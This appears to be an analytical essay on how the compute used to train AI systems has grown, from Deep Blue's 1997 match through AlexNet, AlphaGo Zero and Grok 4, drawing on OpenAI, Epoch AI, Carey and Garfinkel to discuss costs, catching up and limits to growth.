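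Training compute doubled every 3.3 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero if self-play is counted, and every 5.8 months if it is not. The fast growth doesn't depend entirely on counting self-play. Google's translation system of September 2016 took 6.6 × 10^21 operations to train, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months from AlexNet.

Counting self-play also accounts for most of the apparent pause in growth between 2018 and 2021. Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) reports less than one doubling in training computation over that period, after about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3 used only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero with self-play included, but 47 times as much as the translation system, which means a doubling every eight months.

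Readers of Lyzhov's post also disagreed about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II. Lyzhov put its training at 2 × 10^23 operations, and one reader corrected this to 6 × 10^22. Someone else had earlier calculated 2.4 × 10^24, which would have kept growth roughly on OpenAI's trend. The two calculations assumed different numbers of agents, 12 and 600, and different training times. Epoch AI lists 1.1 × 10^23.

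### Deep Blue on the chart

Sevilla and colleagues' early trend reaches 2 × 10^14 operations by 2010. Deep Blue's 1997 match, at 0.9 to 3.8 × 10^17 instructions, took 470 to 1,900 times as much computation. The trend's value for 1997 is about 1.4 × 10^12 operations, and the match took 65,000 to 260,000 times that.

In Epoch AI's table, training runs reach the chess match's total computation in mid-2012. Two of these runs, which used 2.7 × 10^17 and 6.0 × 10^17 operations, came out a few months before AlexNet. If the early trend had continued, learning systems would have reached that total between 2025 and 2029.

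Adding Deep Blue would barely change the slope of the early trend. If the 19 systems in that trend were evenly spread over the period, the doubling time would fall from 21.3 months to about 20, well within the published range. The trends after 2010 wouldn't change.

A chart of the largest AI computations of any kind would look quite different. The largest training run in Epoch AI's table, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 operations. Computation doubled every 5 months from AlexNet to Grok 4, but only about every 11 months from Deep Blue's match to Grok 4. The break around 2012 would remain and might look sharper, because AlexNet used at most five times as much computation as Deep Blue's match 15 years earlier. However, the evidence for slow growth over those 15 years depends on a single chess machine, and including other large programs from the period might show faster growth.

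### Moravec's chart of computers in AI

Moravec's chart *AI's Sudden Boil* includes chess machines because it shows the computing power available to AI programs, not the total computation used in training. Between 1960 and 1990, the price of a computer used in AI research fell from the equivalent of millions of dollars to a few thousand. Researchers got many more machines but not more powerful ones, so a typical program still had about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). After 1990, the price per machine levelled off and power doubled every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

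Computer chess was the main exception. Moravec explains that large computer companies provided their most powerful machines, and researchers developed special hardware, because computer chess was prestigious. Press interest in the 1997 match supports this explanation. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, IBM's press room had space for 90 people, but more than 300 members of the press were accredited.

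Moravec's flat line from 1960 to 1990 and the roughly 100,000-fold rise in training compute over the same years can both be right if training runs became longer. Counting one instruction as one operation, a 1 MIPS computer would take less than a second to perform the amount of computation the trend gives for 1960, and about 22 hours for the 1990 amount. The two are harder to reconcile after 1990. At 1,000 MIPS, the amount for 2000 would take little more than an hour, so either researchers left most of the added computing power unused or the figures are too rough to combine.

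By Moravec's figures, a typical AI program had about 130 MIPS (million instructions per second) of computing power in 1997, while Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess. If computing power had kept doubling every year, ordinary programs would have caught up with Deep Blue in 2011 or 2012. AlexNet roughly matched this projection in 2012, when its two graphics processors averaged a trillion operations a second, a third of Moravec's rating for Deep Blue.

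### Catching up, or a new use for computation

Part of the rise in training compute may have been learning systems catching up with prestige projects, which already had powerful computers in the 1990s. If so, the charts reflect a change in which projects got powerful computers as well as growth in AI's use of computation.

Deep Blue's host computer supports this reading, and its computation can be estimated without converting from chess positions. At 17 per cent of peak speed, OpenAI's usual figure, the host's processors could have done 6.8 × 10^15 operations in 30 days, 34 times the trend's level in 2010. The machine ranked only 259th in the world in 1997, which means that much larger training runs were possible long before they became common.

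The other reading is that training computation is the quantity that matters and its rise is real, because extra computation began to produce better learning. OpenAI's own history supports this. It says that larger training runs had limited value between 2014 and 2016 because dividing the data among more processors brought diminishing returns. New methods then made it worthwhile to use many more chips, including updating a network on very large batches of data, searching automatically for better designs, and AlphaGo Zero's cycle of search and training.

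IBM developed both Deep Blue and TD-Gammon in the 1990s. Deep Blue's host computer could have done all of TD-Gammon's training in about two hours, so IBM had the means to train the program for thousands of times as long. Perhaps the learning researchers couldn't get enough time on such a machine, or perhaps more training wouldn't have improved TD-Gammon much.

Catching up with Deep Blue explains little of the later growth in training computation, even if it was important. AlexNet's training had already reached the number of operations Deep Blue performed in its match, so the 300,000-fold rise that OpenAI measured from AlexNet onward was all growth beyond Deep Blue's total. Training computation grew by about 12 powers of ten from the trend's 2010 level to Grok 4, and reaching Deep Blue's total accounts for about three of them.

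### What the projects cost

Catching up may have taken longer when measured in money. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that IBM spent about $5 million on staging the 1997 match. That figure excludes the machine and the work that led to it, which began with Hsu's first chess computer, ChipTest. Mental Floss' *A Brief History of Deep Blue, IBM's Chess Computer* dates ChipTest to 1985. The cost of developing Deep Blue doesn't seem to be well documented.

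For AlphaGo Zero, Carey estimates about $10 million of computing, including experiments before the final run. He reaches this figure in two ways:

- Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million. Other projects used it too, so Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's share, with electricity and other running costs, at $10–30 million.
- At the public price of $6.50 an hour for a TPU, the final run would have cost $35 million. Carey guesses that Google's own costs were a tenth of that, which gives about $3 million for the final run and $3–10 million for the whole experiment.

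*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* also estimates that repeating the published experiments would cost about $35 million. Most of the difference between this figure and $3 million comes from whose prices one uses.

The budgets for Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero may have been similar, even though AlphaGo Zero's training took 0.4 to 1.7 million times as much computation as Deep Blue's match. Carey cites a long-run tenfold fall in the price of computation every four years. At that rate, computation became about 100,000 times cheaper over the 20 years between the two systems, which accounts for most of the ratio without any increase in spending.

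By contrast, the increase in computation from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero came mostly from higher spending. At the rates Carey considers, the price of computing fell by a factor of 3 to 18 in the five years between them, so spending must have risen between 19,000-fold and 130,000-fold. If AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $3 million, AlexNet's training used only $20 to $160 worth of computing. This matches OpenAI's explanation that growth came mainly from using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI's chart rises so steeply partly because AlexNet's training cost very little.

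AI spending has gone far beyond anything in the Deep Blue era, so catching up with that era's prestige projects can't explain growth since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, the figure OpenAI gave in 2018 for annual spending on computer hardware worldwide.

### Data that would help decide

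A series of chess machines would show whether Deep Blue was typical of what a well-funded project could use. It could start with Belle, which Bell Labs built in the 1970s, and continue through ChipTest and Deep Thought to Deep Blue. Thompson and colleagues have collected search speeds for 31 chess programs, but calculating total computation also requires the instructions per position and the hours each machine ran. If the computation used in training runs rose quickly until it matched that of the chess machines, then grew at a similar pace to theirs, catching up would explain the quick rise well.

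Researchers could test the same idea with spending records, without converting any operations. The records would have to cover all kinds of AI projects since about 1980, including the expert systems that OpenAI leaves out. If total spending changed little around 2012 while the share spent on learning systems jumped, that would be evidence that learning systems were catching up.

To find out whether more computation would have helped learning systems in the 1990s, someone would have to train a network from the period with the methods of its time but much more computation, because neither set of records would show this. A good candidate is LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten digits, which is on OpenAI's extended chart. If it performed nearly as well as AlexNet when given AlexNet's computation and photographs, that would mean researchers in the 1990s mainly lacked resources, though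 these would include 1.2 million labelled photographs as well as computers.

### Whether faster growth is good news

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argues that OpenAI's chart could just as easily be a sign that very capable systems will arrive later, although many people took it as a sign that they would arrive sooner. People already knew roughly how much AI had improved. If computation had grown faster than they thought, each increase in computation had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would also be harder to sustain.

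OpenAI reports a 300,000-fold increase in computation, which is 18 doublings. Slower growth would have produced a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings. Someone who had assumed the slower growth and credited all the progress to computation would have overestimated the gain from each doubling more than sixfold.

Garfinkel adds that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually see fast-rising research spending as a reason to worry about future progress. He accepts that AI could be an exception, for instance if systems suddenly became much more capable after passing some threshold of computation, but he wants a clear argument that it is one.

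Adding Deep Blue doesn't strengthen this argument. It leaves the growth from 2012 to 2018 unchanged, since AlexNet was already at Deep Blue's level. Between 1997 and 2017, computation doubled about 37 times if we start from the early trend and end at AlphaGo Zero, but only 19 to 21 times if we start from Deep Blue's match. Measured from Deep Blue, the same progress took about half as many doublings, so each doubling seems to have produced nearly twice as much progress. But AI also improved between 1997 and 2012, while the largest known computation hardly grew. This suggests that algorithms and data contributed a good deal, and that any calculation crediting all progress to computation overstates the effect of each doubling.

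Deep Blue better supports Garfinkel's doubts about whether growth can last. IBM got its publicity from the match, and the machine never played again. Game-playing systems later had a similar peak, and Epoch AI's earlier count includes none above 10^23 operations after 2021. Language models took over, and their revenue can sustain growth much longer than publicity can.

Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon if nothing major changed, but by 2026 it had not slowed. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. He could still be right that each doubling of computation brings smaller gains, because a point has no fixed meaning outside the index.

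### How Carey's limits have fared

In 2018, Carey calculated when the growth in computation would become unaffordable. With computation growing tenfold a year and its price falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, it would reach $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four years, and $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US economic output, in five to six years. A large drop in hardware prices might add three or four years, so he concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that it could end sooner.

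Growth in training computation fell below the trend long before spending reached either limit. At Carey's rate, the largest training run of early 2022 would have used about 1.1 × 10^27 operations. Google's PaLM of April 2022, the largest in Epoch AI's table at about that time, used 2.5 × 10^24, about 450 times less. Even Grok 4, three years later, used less than half of Carey's projection for 2022. Lyzhov estimated in 2021 that an experiment on the trend line would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. Large companies could have paid that, but apparently none thought it worthwhile.

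If Carey's estimate of $3 million for AlphaGo Zero's final training run and his range for the decline in computing prices are right, Grok 4's final run would have cost between about $110 million and $2.1 billion. Both figures are far below his $20 billion spending limit for a private company.

Carey also asked when training runs would reach the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median estimate he used gives 7 million petaflop/s-days, which he expected the trend to reach within 3.5 years. Grok 4 came close after seven years, at 5.8 million. By the lowest estimate, which Carey attributes to Moravec, 200 petaflop/s-days would be enough, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that in 2017. AlphaGo Zero could play only Go, so reaching the estimated computation means little unless the algorithm is also as efficient as the brain's, a condition Carey included.

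More recent forecasts of a slowdown are based on limits to time and chip supply as well as money. Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips, but the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the supply. If that share stopped rising and they kept devoting the same fraction of it to their largest runs, training compute would double about every nine months instead of every five.
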